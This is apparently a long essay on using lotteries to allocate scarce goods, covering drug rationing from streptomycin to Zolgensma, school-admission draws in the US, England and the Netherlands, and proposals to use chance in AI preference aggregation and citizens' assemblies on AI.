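British doctors had already used chance to allocate a scarce drug, though more to test it than to be fair. In 1947 Britain had very little streptomycin, a new American antibiotic for tuberculosis, and few dollars to buy more. The Medical Research Council set some aside for patients with forms of the disease that were almost always fatal without it. It used another part in a trial for young adults with severe tuberculosis in both lungs that surgeons could not treat. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to prepare sealed envelopes, which assigned 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone.

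Within six months, four of the 55 patients given the drug and 14 of the 52 in the control group had died. The council justified withholding a promising drug partly on the grounds that it was too scarce for most patients to have had it anyway. But the patients in the control group did not know that they were in a trial, so they could not have agreed to the draw. Doctors now ask patients for consent first.

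### Betaseron, 1993

In the summer of 1993 American regulators approved Betaseron, the first drug shown to help against multiple sclerosis, after it reduced relapses in a trial of 372 patients. Its distributor, Berlex, could at first supply only about 20,000 patients, perhaps a fifth of those who might benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lottery Set Up for Dispensing New MS Drug*. The drug worked much less well if patients took it intermittently, so sharing the supply among more patients would have wasted it.

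Berlex held a lottery instead. Neurologists had until 15 September to register patients in the early stages of the relapsing form of the disease. *Experimental Drug is Prize In a Highly Unusual Lottery* (Lewin, 1994) reported that 67,000 people entered and that a computer put them in random order. With 20,000 places, an entrant had about a 30 percent chance of starting at once. The others moved up as production grew, and Berlex expected to supply everyone by about 1995, so the lottery decided how long people waited.

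Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist, praised the plan, but according to the Roanoke Times' *MS Patients Angered by Plan for Drug Lottery* (1993), patients complained that they had heard a great deal about the drug's promise and nothing about a shortage. Even a good lottery number did not guarantee treatment. Some patients got the drug free and others paid according to their means, but BioCentury's *Conflicting interests intersect on Betaseron* (1994) describes disappointing early sales, which the parent company blamed on insurance problems.

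### HIV drugs, 1995 and 1996

Protease inhibitors were the most promising AIDS drugs of the mid-1990s, but they were difficult to make. In June 1995 Hoffmann-La Roche offered one of them, saquinavir, free by lottery to patients with advanced AIDS who were not in clinical trials. The Los Angeles Times' *New AIDS Drug to Be Offered Via Lottery* (1995) reports that a patients' representative, Alberto Avendano of the National Association of People With AIDS, had proposed a lottery. The first draw had 2,280 places, and demand was so high that the company added 2,000 in a second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hoffman-LaRoche Expands Lottery for AIDS Drug* (1995). An outside firm managed the registration.

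Hunt (1995) reported in *Aids victims in drugs lottery* that British activists called the American lotteries "inhuman" and that critics dismissed them as a way to create publicity and demand. Sharp (1997) made the most detailed complaint in *Call To Arms*. He was running out of treatments himself and thought the companies were keeping the supply small. They provided about 7,000 places for three protease inhibitors, while earlier programmes had supplied one AIDS drug to 32,000 people and another to 23,000. He wrote that pharmacies sometimes had plenty of a drug within 72 hours of regulators approving it for sale.

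A company with full shelves after approval could not necessarily have treated thousands more people several months earlier. But Sharp's objection is serious. Even a perfectly fair draw doesn't let patients check whether the shortage is real, so people who distrust the company need to inspect its factory as well as its lottery.

A third company, Abbott, planned to give its drug ritonavir to 2,000 people worldwide. The Roanoke Times (1995) reported that Americans with very low CD4 immune cell counts (50 or less) would enter a lottery, while doctors would choose the patients in other countries. France was to receive 100 places, and its officials asked for advice on how to fill them. In January 1996, a trial suggested that ritonavir cut the short-term risk of death nearly in half. About 18,000 French patients now seemed to need it. Abbott hoped to supply another 1,000 a month from April, but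 at that rate it would have taken a year and a half to reach them all.

In its *Avis du 26 février 1996* (1996), the national AIDS council (Conseil national du sida) recommended regional draws among patients who met firm medical criteria. Those not drawn would receive the best existing treatment until the next draw. Ten days later the national ethics committee (CCNE) disagreed. In its *Recommandation on making available an antiviral treatment for AIDS* (1996), the committee conceded that only a draw could guarantee equal chances where no rational ranking was possible, but it feared that patients would feel like numbers and lose confidence in doctors who admitted they could not decide. It wanted treatment centres to receive doses in proportion to their number of eligible patients, medical committees to rank those patients, and a local draw only as a last resort.

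The draw never took place. About a year later, the government told the Assemblée nationale that it had always said there would be no draw, and called the debate a little surreal. Dalgalarrondo and Urfalino (2002), in *Tragic Choice, Controversy, and Public Decision-making*, point out that drug shortages of this kind are temporary and recur with each new drug. This may be why governments rarely prepare for them. Officials who wait a few months may find that the shortage has ended, although some patients will die before then.

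The ethics committee was probably right that the public would dislike a lottery. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 COVID-19 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half judged a lottery, and half judged a committee of independent doctors who would pick the nurses likely to benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country. The question favoured the committee by assuming it would be impartial.

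Thomas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch students had to choose which of two dying patients should get a hospital bed. Most students said the two were equally deserving, yet only 17 percent tossed a coin, and the rest picked a patient themselves. This is good evidence for Elster's suspicion that people would rather choose without a reason than admit they have none.

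### Health insurance in Oregon, 2008

Oregon drew lots for health insurance. Budget cuts had closed one of its public programmes for poor adults to new members, but by early 2008 the state had money for about 10,000 more. Almost 90,000 people signed up for the lottery in five weeks. To qualify for the programme, they had to be aged 19 to 64, live below the poverty line, have few assets and have been uninsured for six months.

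The state checked these conditions after the draw. It selected about 35,000 people, but only about 60 percent returned the application, and officials rejected about half of those, mostly because the applicants earned too much. About 30 percent of those selected got insurance. A winner could also enrol the other adults in the household, which unintentionally gave households with more entrants a better chance. If each name had one chance in three, a couple who both signed up had about a 56 percent chance of at least one being drawn.

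Economists led by Amy Finkelstein and Katherine Baicker used the draw to study what insurance does. This is usually hard to measure because people who get insurance may be sicker or more careful than people who don't. The lottery made winners and losers alike on average, once the researchers allowed for household size. Winning raised the chance of having this insurance by only about 25 percentage points, so they multiplied the differences between winners and losers by about four to estimate the effect on people who were insured because they won.

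Researchers found that people who gained Medicaid, the public insurance for the poor, through Oregon's lottery used more health care, had less medical debt and were about nine percentage points less likely to screen positive for depression. After two years there was no clear improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out useful gains. One benefit of the lottery was that it produced this evidence, which a queue could not have done. The evidence did little for the people who lost, however, and the state could have ended the shortage by spending more. In 2014 Oregon used federal money to open Medicaid to nearly all poor adults.

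### Zolgensma, 2020

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles and, in its most severe form, usually kills untreated children before age two. Zolgensma, a gene therapy given once, cost about $2.1 million in the United States. For 2020 its maker, Novartis, offered up to 100 free doses to children under two in countries that had not yet approved the drug. The company said it could not make enough for everyone, and from February it chose recipients by lottery every two weeks.

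Patient groups, including SMA Europe and the British group TreatSMA, objected to what they called a health lottery. The disease does irreversible damage while a child waits, and an equal draw gives no priority to the children closest to losing the ability to swallow or breathe. The age limit also made the chances less equal than they looked. If each child had a 5 percent chance in every draw, a baby eligible for a full year would have about a 74 percent chance of winning at some point, while a child who turned two after four draws would have only 19 percent.

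Ranking the children by need would have required doctors to compare medical records from many countries, and might have favored families with better doctors. Still, if specialists could agree that some children needed the drug much sooner, Novartis could have treated those children first or given them better chances in the draw.

### Ten doses for thirty patients

Suppose a hospital has 10 doses of a drug for 30 patients. Ten are at high risk, and each has a 20 percent chance of dying without the drug. The other 20 each have a 10 percent chance. The drug prevents all these deaths. The hospital wants every patient to have some chance of getting a dose, but wants high-risk patients to have twice the chance of the others.

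If the others have a chance of *p* and the high-risk patients have 2*p*, the expected number of doses is

10 × 2*p* + 20 × *p* = 10,

so *p* is 25 percent and 2*p* is 50 percent. An easy way to get exactly these chances is to hold two draws, one for five doses among the 10 high-risk patients and another for five among the other 20.

A more obvious method is to put two tickets in a hat for each high-risk patient and one for each of the others, then draw until ten different people have won. This doesn't quite double a high-risk patient's chances, because a patient who has already won gains nothing from a second ticket.

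| Method | Chance if high-risk | Chance for others | Deaths prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |
| Two tickets in one hat | 47% | 27% | 1.47 |
| Two separate draws | 50% | 25% | 1.50 |
| All doses to the high-risk group | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

Giving the others a chance therefore saves 0.5 fewer lives on average than treating the high-risk group first. That is hard to justify if the hospital is sure of the risks. A weighted lottery makes more sense when the estimates are rough, or when the groups differ in a way that makes one group's claim stronger without settling who should be treated.

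The University of Pittsburgh's health system used the two-ticket method in the winter of 2021–22 to allocate an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) report in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* that the health system had 450 courses for 10,834 patients and entered the 1,800 who lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice. About 7.3 percent of those patients won, compared with 3.5 percent of the rest. The second ticket roughly doubled their chances because, with so few courses available, hardly anyone would have had both tickets drawn. In September 2025, Thomas and colleagues described the use of lotteries in health care as relatively limited.

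Only 125 of Pittsburgh's 450 winners received the drug. Of the rest, 181 declined it, 86 did not answer repeated calls, and most of the others turned out to be ineligible, for example because they had caught COVID-19. The double entries had raised the number of Black winners to 41, from about 32 in a simulated lottery with equal odds, but only three of the 41 were treated. Staff had more trouble reaching Black patients by telephone, and those they reached were less likely to accept the drug.

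## Lotteries for school places in the United States and England

School lotteries are much more common than lotteries for scarce drugs, but less is at stake, because a child who loses a draw for a popular school still goes to school somewhere. Officials usually sort applicants into priority groups first, such as siblings of current pupils and then children who live nearby, and draw lots only within the group where places run out.

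Suppose a school has 100 places and gives priority to siblings, then to local children. If 30 siblings and 50 local children apply, they all get in, and everyone else draws for the last 20 places. If 30 siblings and 120 local children apply, the local children draw for the remaining 70 places, and nobody from farther away has a chance. A child's chance of admission can therefore depend more on their priority group than on the draw.

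### Charter schools and city-wide matching

American charter schools receive public money but operate independently of the local school district. To qualify for federal charter school grants, a school with more applicants than places must admit pupils by lottery, as Education World's *No Educator Left Behind* explains. The lottery stops the school from picking the children who are easiest to teach. It doesn't affect who applies, so a school that advertises only in prosperous neighbourhoods can still end up with prosperous pupils.

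The federal Education Department used to threaten to withhold money from charter schools that held weighted lotteries. Education Week's *Education Department Offers Guidance on Charter Lotteries* (2014) reported that the department had relented and that schools could now favour disadvantaged pupils if state law allowed it. Federal law now permits grants to schools that give such pupils "slightly better chances". The Colorado League of Charter Schools describes a version in which disadvantaged pupils get two chances and everyone else gets one. When places are scarce, a double chance is more than a slight advantage, as Pittsburgh's lottery for an antibody drug showed.

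When schools hold separate lotteries, one child can get three offers and another none. New York City avoids this by filling its public high schools together. Each family ranks the programmes it wants, and each applicant gets one random number, a long string of digits and letters, which is used at every programme that has a lottery in its admissions. *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) explains how families can use the number to estimate their odds before they finalise their list.

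The matching works in rounds:

1. The computer enters every pupil at their first choice.
2. At each school it ranks the applicants by priority group and then by random number. It provisionally keeps as many as there are places and rejects the rest.
3. It enters each rejected pupil at their next choice and compares them with the pupils that school is holding, one of whom may now lose a place.
4. It stops when no rejected pupil has a school left to try.

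### Three pupils and two schools

A city could also give each pupil a separate random number at every school. This can produce worse matches than giving each pupil one number for all schools, though it may seem fairer because a child with a bad number at one school could still get a good one at another. Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place each and give no one priority. Ana prefers South, while Bea and Cal prefer North. All three would accept either school, and the lowest number wins.

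| | Ana | Bea | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | South | North | North |
| Number at North | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Number at South | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place each and draw separate lottery numbers, with lower numbers winning. Bea and Cal both apply to North, where Cal gets the place because he has number 2 and Bea has 3. Bea then applies to South, where she has number 1 and takes the place from Ana. Ana then applies to North, where she has number 1 and takes the place from Cal, who is then rejected by South. Ana ends up at North and Bea at South, so each has the place the other wanted. Officials cannot simply let them swap, because Cal had a better number than Bea at North and could fairly object to her getting in.

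If the city uses the South numbers at both schools, Bea comes first and gets North, Ana comes second and gets South, and Cal again gets no place. The same two pupils have places, but this time both have their first choice.

Under either method, each pupil misses out in a third of all possible draws. With one number per pupil, an average of 1.67 pupils get their first choice, compared with 1.33 with separate numbers. In this example, the two winners never want to swap places when each pupil has a single number, but they do in one draw out of six with separate numbers. Amsterdam had this problem in 2015, when it used separate numbers and parents went to court for permission to exchange places. The parents lost, and the city switched to a single number the next year.

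### What the losers lost

School lotteries, like Oregon's draw for health insurance, let researchers compare winners with losers. *Who Benefits from KIPP?* (2012), by Joshua Angrist and colleagues, used this method to study a charter middle school in Lynn, Massachusetts. The school was part of KIPP, a network known for long school days and strict discipline. Some winners went elsewhere and some losers got in later, so the researchers used the draw to estimate the effect of each extra year pupils spent at the school because they had won.

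A year there raised mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.12. The mathematics gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Pupils with low earlier scores, special educational needs or limited English gained most.

These effects are large, so the children who lost the lottery missed something valuable. But the study covers only one school and leaves out children whose families never applied, who might have gained more or less than those who did. A national study for the Education Department in 2010 compared lottery winners and losers at 36 charter middle schools in 15 states and found no significant effect on test scores on average. It also left out schools with too few applicants to need a lottery, and those schools may be worse than the popular ones.

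### Lowell High School

Lowell, a public high school in San Francisco, admitted pupils on their academic record for more than a century. By 2020 it used marks and state test scores from the seventh and eighth grades. That October, the school board switched Lowell for one year to the lottery system used by the city's other high schools, because the pandemic had left it without these marks and scores, according to SFUSD's *Board of Education Approves Lowell High School Admissions Change* (2020). In February 2021 the board made the change permanent.

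Supporters of the lottery wanted Lowell's pupils to better reflect the city's population. EdSource's *Elite public high school in San Francisco now open to all* reported that fewer than 2 percent of Lowell's pupils were Black, compared with 8 percent in the district, and fewer than 12 percent were Latino, compared with 32 percent. Most of Lowell's pupils were Asian American, and many families saw the lottery as an attack on children who had worked for a place. They also objected to the way the board had acted. In late 2021 a judge ruled that the board had broken California's open-meeting law, but too late to change admissions for 2022.

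In February 2022 voters removed three board members by about three to one (Jacobs, 2022). The lottery was only one issue in the vote. Parents were also angry that schools had stayed closed for so long and that the board had spent time on a plan to rename dozens of them. One of the three members, Alison Collins, had also written tweets that many people considered anti-Asian.

The mayor appointed three replacements, whose votes were decisive in June when the board voted four to three to restore selection. Local News Matters' *SF Board of Education votes to return merit-based admissions to Lowell High* (2022) notes that the superintendent had asked to keep the lottery for another year. SFist's *Post-Recall School Board Reinstates Lowell High's Merit-Based Admissions* (2022) reports that the lottery had made Lowell more diverse. Kevine Boggess, who voted to keep the lottery, asked why the district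 should have a public school that people considered superior to others.

The San Francisco Chronicle found that about 24 percent of the first lottery class received at least one D or F in their first term, compared with 8 percent of the previous year's class. Some of that increase probably reflects weaker preparation. But these pupils had also spent most of eighth grade learning from home, so the comparison cannot separate the lottery's effect from the pandemic's.

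Lowell's applicants, like the students in Elster's example of the lowered A papers, knew that a ranking existed, and many had spent years trying to rise in it. One can answer that grades partly measure the help a child gets at home. But Boggess's question went further. If no public school should be better than the others, the remedy is to improve the others, which drawing lots for Lowell does not do.

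San Francisco's elementary schools have had their own lottery since 2011, with priority for siblings and for children from areas with the lowest test scores, among others. On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5 to 2 to replace it. From autumn 2028 every child will have a place at a neighbourhood school, and families can apply elsewhere only for certain programmes, such as language immersion. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that supporters of the change thought the lottery favoured families with time to study their options. In a survey of nearly 3,000 people, however, only 48 percent said the new plan would meet their needs, while 72 percent said so of an alternative that kept more choice. As Boehm (2026) points out in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, people who dislike a lottery do not necessarily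 prefer what replaces it.

### England's rules

English state schools with too many applicants must follow the Department for Education's *School Admissions Code* (2021). Each school publishes its admission criteria in order of priority. Children in care, or adopted from care, generally come first, often followed by criteria based on siblings, catchment area and distance from the school. Every school also needs a fair way to break any remaining ties, and some councils use random selection only for this. Buckinghamshire Council's *Random Allocation Procedure*, for example, covers twins and children who live exactly the same distance from a school.

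Schools may give chance a larger role, which the Code calls random allocation, with three main restrictions. They must explain clearly how the draw will work, and someone independent of the school must supervise it. A local authority must not make chance the principal criterion at every school whose admissions it controls. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Random allocation procedure* also requires the supervisor to be independent of the council's admissions team. That rule is stricter than the one in Latvia, where defence ministry officials supervised the ministry's own draw.

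If a place comes free later, the school must hold a fresh draw among the tied children on the waiting list, rather than offer the place to the child who narrowly missed in the first draw. A family that joined the list last week has the same chance as one that has waited for months, so families who hear about the school first have no advantage, but a child can narrowly miss a place repeatedly.

Ministers used to be more enthusiastic about random allocation. Local Government Lawyer's *The changing face of school admissions* quotes an earlier version of the Code, which began its section on the subject by stating that random allocation "can be good practice". In April 2026 the schools minister, Georgia Gould, said that the government would consult on a revised version of the 2021 Code later that year (Gould 2026, *Schools*).

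### Brighton and Hove

The government had allowed school lotteries partly to stop affluent parents from securing places by moving near popular schools. In 2008 Brighton and Hove became the first English local authority to adopt them across its area, according to The Telegraph's *Selection by lottery could be just the ticket* (2008). The council divided the city into six catchment areas. Children had priority for the school or schools in their catchment, and if too many of them applied, a draw rather than distance decided who got places.

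Suppose 300 children in a school's catchment area want its 240 places. If the school admits the 240 who live nearest, a child beside the gate is certain to get in and one at the far edge has no chance. A lottery among all 300 gives each of them an 80 percent chance. A child just across the catchment boundary has almost no chance under either system.

Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that only two of the city's nine secondary schools, Dorothy Stringer and Blatchington Mill, had to use the draw in the first year. The share of families who got one of their three preferences rose from 93.3 to 96.5 percent.

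Allen, Burgess and McKenna (2010), in *The early impact of Brighton and Hove's school admission reforms*, tested whether the reform had mixed rich and poor children more evenly by comparing Brighton with similar cities that had not reformed. They found no significant change in how pupils sorted themselves among schools. If anything, their estimates suggested slightly more segregation between richer and poorer pupils. The published version, *The short-run impact of using lotteries for school admissions*, reports an increase in sorting.

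One improvement was that children's earlier test scores became a weaker predictor of which school they attended. The University of Bristol's *Catchment areas undermine hopes for Brighton lottery* reports that the link between a neighbourhood's poverty and the quality of its children's schools also changed. Some pupils from wealthier neighbourhoods went to less successful schools than they could have expected before, while the pupils who gained were more scattered.

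The researchers thought the catchment boundaries mattered most. If a catchment covers only an expensive neighbourhood, a fair draw within it will still fill the school with children from that neighbourhood. The evaluation covers only the first years and tests the new catchments and the draw together, so it cannot show what effect a citywide draw would have had.

Families who had paid more for a house near a good school had a real grievance, because they had relied on a published rule that the council then changed. That is a reason to give plenty of notice, but not to keep the old rule forever. They could also say that a nearby school lets children walk there and keep their friends. But if distance decides who gets a place, house prices rise near the best schools, and families can in effect buy places there.

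In 2011 the education secretary, Michael Gove, promised to ban "area-wide lotteries", as le Duc (2011) reported in *Brighton and Hove school admissions lottery under threat*. A limit on local authorities' use of lotteries followed. Brighton could keep its draws because it applied catchment areas and other priorities first and used the draws only to break ties.

In February 2025 Brighton and Hove councillors voted 38 to 11 for new rules covering admissions from September 2026 (Brighton and Hove News, *Councillors hold key vote on secondary school admissions changes*, 2025). Children eligible for free school meals get priority for up to 30 percent of places. Four schools reserve 5 percent of places for children from catchments that contain only one school. Families can name four schools instead of three, and part of Whitehawk, one of the city's poorer areas, joined the catchment of two popular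 schools.

The council also wanted to cut the intake at Dorothy Stringer and Blatchington Mill by 30 pupils each. The national schools adjudicator upheld most of the new rules in October 2025 but blocked those two cuts, which would have sent an estimated 60 local children to schools outside their catchment, according to Brighton and Hove News' *Pupil numbers likely to fall even more at undersubscribed schools* (2025).

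Parents had feared that many children would lose places near home. In March 2026, nearly 85 percent of pupils (1,921 of 2,270) got their first choice, up from 81 percent the year before. Only five got none of their preferences (Booker-Lewis 2026, *More pupils to go to first choice secondary school than last year*). But fewer children had applied and families could list an extra school, so the new priorities may explain little of the improvement. The figures also don't show whether poorer children got into the popular schools, which was the purpose of the reform.

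### The Dutch pupil who kept losing

The Netherlands used a weighted lottery to admit medical students from the 1970s. Applicants with higher marks in their final school examinations had better chances, but nobody was certain of a place. In 1996 Meike Vernooy finished school with an average of 9.6 out of 10. She had already worked in the research laboratories at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, which wanted her as a student. She lost the lottery, in which 6,072 applicants competed for 1,750 places, according to Tes' *Lottery costs top medical student university place*. Ramaker says in *Selecting university students* that she lost three times in all.

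A weighted lottery is bound to produce such cases. If the best pupils had a 50 percent chance each year, one in eight of those who entered three times would lose every time. The public could accept that rule in general and still be outraged when it heard about one of the losers, especially one whose university had offered to take her.

Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* explains that the government later admitted everyone with an average of 8 or more and kept the draw for the rest. This policy is close to what Piller recommends for unequal claims. It addressed Vernooy's complaint but gave pupils with a 7.9 a new one, because they could miss a place that was certain for somebody with an 8.0.

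The government abolished the lottery in 2017 so that talent and motivation would decide instead of chance, according to DUB's *Lottery system makes a comeback at Dutch universities*. Universities then designed their own tests and questionnaires, which critics also found arbitrary. Erasmus Magazine's *Do medicine programmes actually want to introduce the lottery system again?* cites research showing that selection disadvantaged applicants from migrant families and those without highly educated parents. More than forty pupils told a student lobby group that they had repeated a school year to raise their marks.

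It is unclear whether selection produced better doctors. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system* describes a 2017 study at Groningen that found little difference between the results of selected students and those admitted by lot, while Maastricht University reported that its selected students did better. If the difference is small, high scorers have a weaker case for priority, because their marks are less useful for predicting who will be a good doctor. They can still argue that they earned a place by working for it, but that means treating the place as a prize rather than as training for a job.

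In 2023 the Dutch changed the law again to let each oversubscribed programme choose between selection and a weighted or unweighted lottery. According to Proctor's *Dutch universities implement lottery system to increase diversity of medical students*, eight medical schools told the newspaper Trouw that they planned to replace selection wholly or partly with a lottery. Erasmus Magazine found five medical programmes that still selected their students, some using personality tests that doctors and psychologists distrusted.

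## Proposals to draw lots over what an AI does

When the people an AI system serves want it to do different things and it can do only one of them, somebody has to choose. Researchers have proposed using chance to decide what the system does in a particular case, to combine people's preferences when training a model, and to pick citizens who advise on rules for AI. A lottery could also decide who controls a system permanently, though that idea is much less developed.

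### Bargaining before a draw

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote by "proportional chances", where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Although the rule was not designed for AI, it could also work for delegates of different groups of people who share an AI.

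Suppose 60 delegates want option A, 30 want B and 10 want C. Each values their favourite at 100 points and the other two at zero. Someone then suggests a compromise, D, worth 80 points to everyone.

| Delegates | A wins by majority vote | Draw without a deal | Everyone votes for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for A | 100 | 60 on average | 80 |
| 30 for B | 0 | 30 on average | 80 |
| 10 for C | 0 | 10 on average | 80 |

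In an ordinary vote, the 60 would win and have no reason to compromise. If they expect lots to be drawn instead, they have a 40 percent chance of getting nothing, so they should accept any compromise worth more than 60 points to them.

Even ten votes can be worth bargaining for. If the majority thinks C would be a disaster, worth minus 300 points, a 10 percent chance of C lowers their expected score by 30 points. Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage that majorities must bargain with small minorities. But a small group could also exploit the rule by threatening to vote for something everyone else dreads.

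A real draw might still select an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain as if there will be a draw and then choosing the option with the most votes. If everyone agrees on D, it gets all 100 votes and wins. If the talks fail, A wins with 60 votes and the minorities lose the chances they thought they had.

This works only if the delegates don't know that the most popular option will win. If the 60 knew, they would reject D and take A. Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary delegates don't know this, but they admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception. An AI developer could perhaps use the trick with simulated delegates, but not with real people who can read the rules.

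A draw is also less useful when the AI is dividing something like money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. If three theories held 60, 30 and 10 votes, their charities would receive £600, £300 and £100 from a budget of £1,000. Drawing lots separately for every pound would give almost the same result with more work.

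### Following one person chosen at random

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train the model to give the kind of response those people prefer. The usual method pools everyone's comparisons, so it has no explicit rule for handling disagreement.

One such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person and does whatever that person would choose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a way to train AI. Its main attraction is that nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Your answers matter only if you are drawn, and then you want the model to follow your real wishes.

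Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because their delegates bargain first and may vote for a compromise. Without bargaining, a random dictator can miss good compromises. If half the people rank X first, half rank Y first and everyone thinks Z is nearly as good as their favourite, the dictator will never choose Z.

Developers could draw one person and build the whole model around that person's preferences, or draw somebody new for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the two methods are equally good for everyone on average. But the risks are very different. Suppose 60 percent of people want one style of answer, 40 percent want another, and the model answers 1,000 questions. With a new draw each time, the minority has about a 95 percent chance of getting its way on between 370 and 430 questions. With a single draw, it gets its way on all 1,000 or on none.

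The developers may not need to hold a draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that varies its answers can match the average results of a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes. They also show that ordinary training already resembles a lottery, because on average the model does as well for each person as if it picked a random labeller for every question and copied that labeller's choice. Whoever recruits the labellers therefore decides whose wishes have a chance, much as the Medici's officials did when they filled the bags in Florence. Random dictatorship makes these chances explicit, but the designers still set them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues say this will "concentrate power in whoever sets them".

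Random dictatorship also gives no weight to how much people care. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 point from one answer, and a tenth person would gain 100 from another. Random dictatorship picks the nine people's answer 90 percent of the time and produces a total of about 18 points on average, while always picking the other answer would produce 100. A majority vote would produce only 9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do in such cases compared with the best possible total.

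They then estimated real people's preferences from four sets of data, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the highest possible total benefit in all four, because small groups with very strong preferences did not face large, nearly indifferent majorities. When people chose consistently, it also spread the benefits more evenly than the other rules tested. But among the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot responses, random dictatorship, ordinary training and the rule that maximised the total benefit each left some worse off than if the model had answered at random.

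As an alternative, they tested a minimum level of welfare for everyone, which protected those people but lowered average welfare. All these results were calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody has yet shown how people would react to an AI that openly worked this way.

### When majorities go round in circles

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues propose a rule that uses chance much more sparingly. They illustrate it with three people who rank three colours.

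| Choice | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Majority voting produces a cycle here, since red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one.

A maximal lottery is a set of chances that no other option, or mixture of options, can beat on average in majority votes. Here it gives each colour one chance in three. Always choosing green instead would gain nothing on average, because green beats red by one vote, loses to blue by one vote and ties with itself. If red had a chance of one half and the other two had a quarter each, always choosing green would win by one vote half the time and lose by one vote only a quarter of the time, so these chances are not a maximal lottery.

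Random dictatorship gives the same result as the maximal lottery for Ana, Bob and Carla, but the two rules differ when one option beats each of the others in a majority vote. Suppose two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Random dictatorship would choose red 40 percent of the time. The maximal lottery always chooses blue, because three of the five prefer it to either alternative. The maximal lottery therefore settles deadlocks between majorities but gives an outvoted minority no share of the decisions.

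Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons from invented voters and used them to train the model to name a favourite colour. With the five voters above, ordinary training produced the answer red almost every time, because red wins more comparisons in total once green is included. Training designed to imitate a maximal lottery produced blue. With the three voters with cyclic preferences, the second method produced each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary training arbitrarily settled on green.

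This seems to contradict the finding that ordinary training already resembles a lottery among labellers. But Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model whose answers are as varied as the labels, whereas Maura-Rivero and colleagues kept training theirs to give whatever answer scored highest. The amount of chance left in a real chatbot therefore depends on how its developers train it.

The colour experiment shows that the method can work on a very simple question, but gives little evidence of how it would handle real disputes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes some of the research connecting such rules to AI training as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

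### Citizens who advise on AI

Citizens' assemblies and similar panels have recently discussed rules for AI, but the main ones could only advise.

In November 2025 a Swiss technical university and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 volunteered to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a weighted lottery, adjusting each person's chance to balance the group by age, sex, education and politics. About 49 percent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of all respondents, and the draw lowered the share to 38 percent. People on the political right made up 11 percent of respondents but only 7 percent of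 volunteers, and the draw raised their share to 8 percent.

The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. The organisers called the proposals a "working basis" and promised only to publicise them and explore how they might influence policy.

Stanford University ran two similar exercises that autumn. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed that state's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The second exercise involved six companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and 503 people in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about letting AI agents handle medical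 or financial tasks, but less so if users could approve an action before it became final. The organisers describe the 503 people as representative samples, but may not have drawn them by lot. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event "public consultation", so the companies remained free to ignore the answers.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that AI companies have made little use of what the public tells them. As she recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Anthropic helped collect principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and refined a model on them, which made its answers less biased in some areas. Yet a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new "constitution" that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. Landemore wants a worldwide consultation that ends in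 a global citizens' assembly. No court could enforce the resulting principles, but she hopes ignoring them would hurt the reputations of governments and companies.

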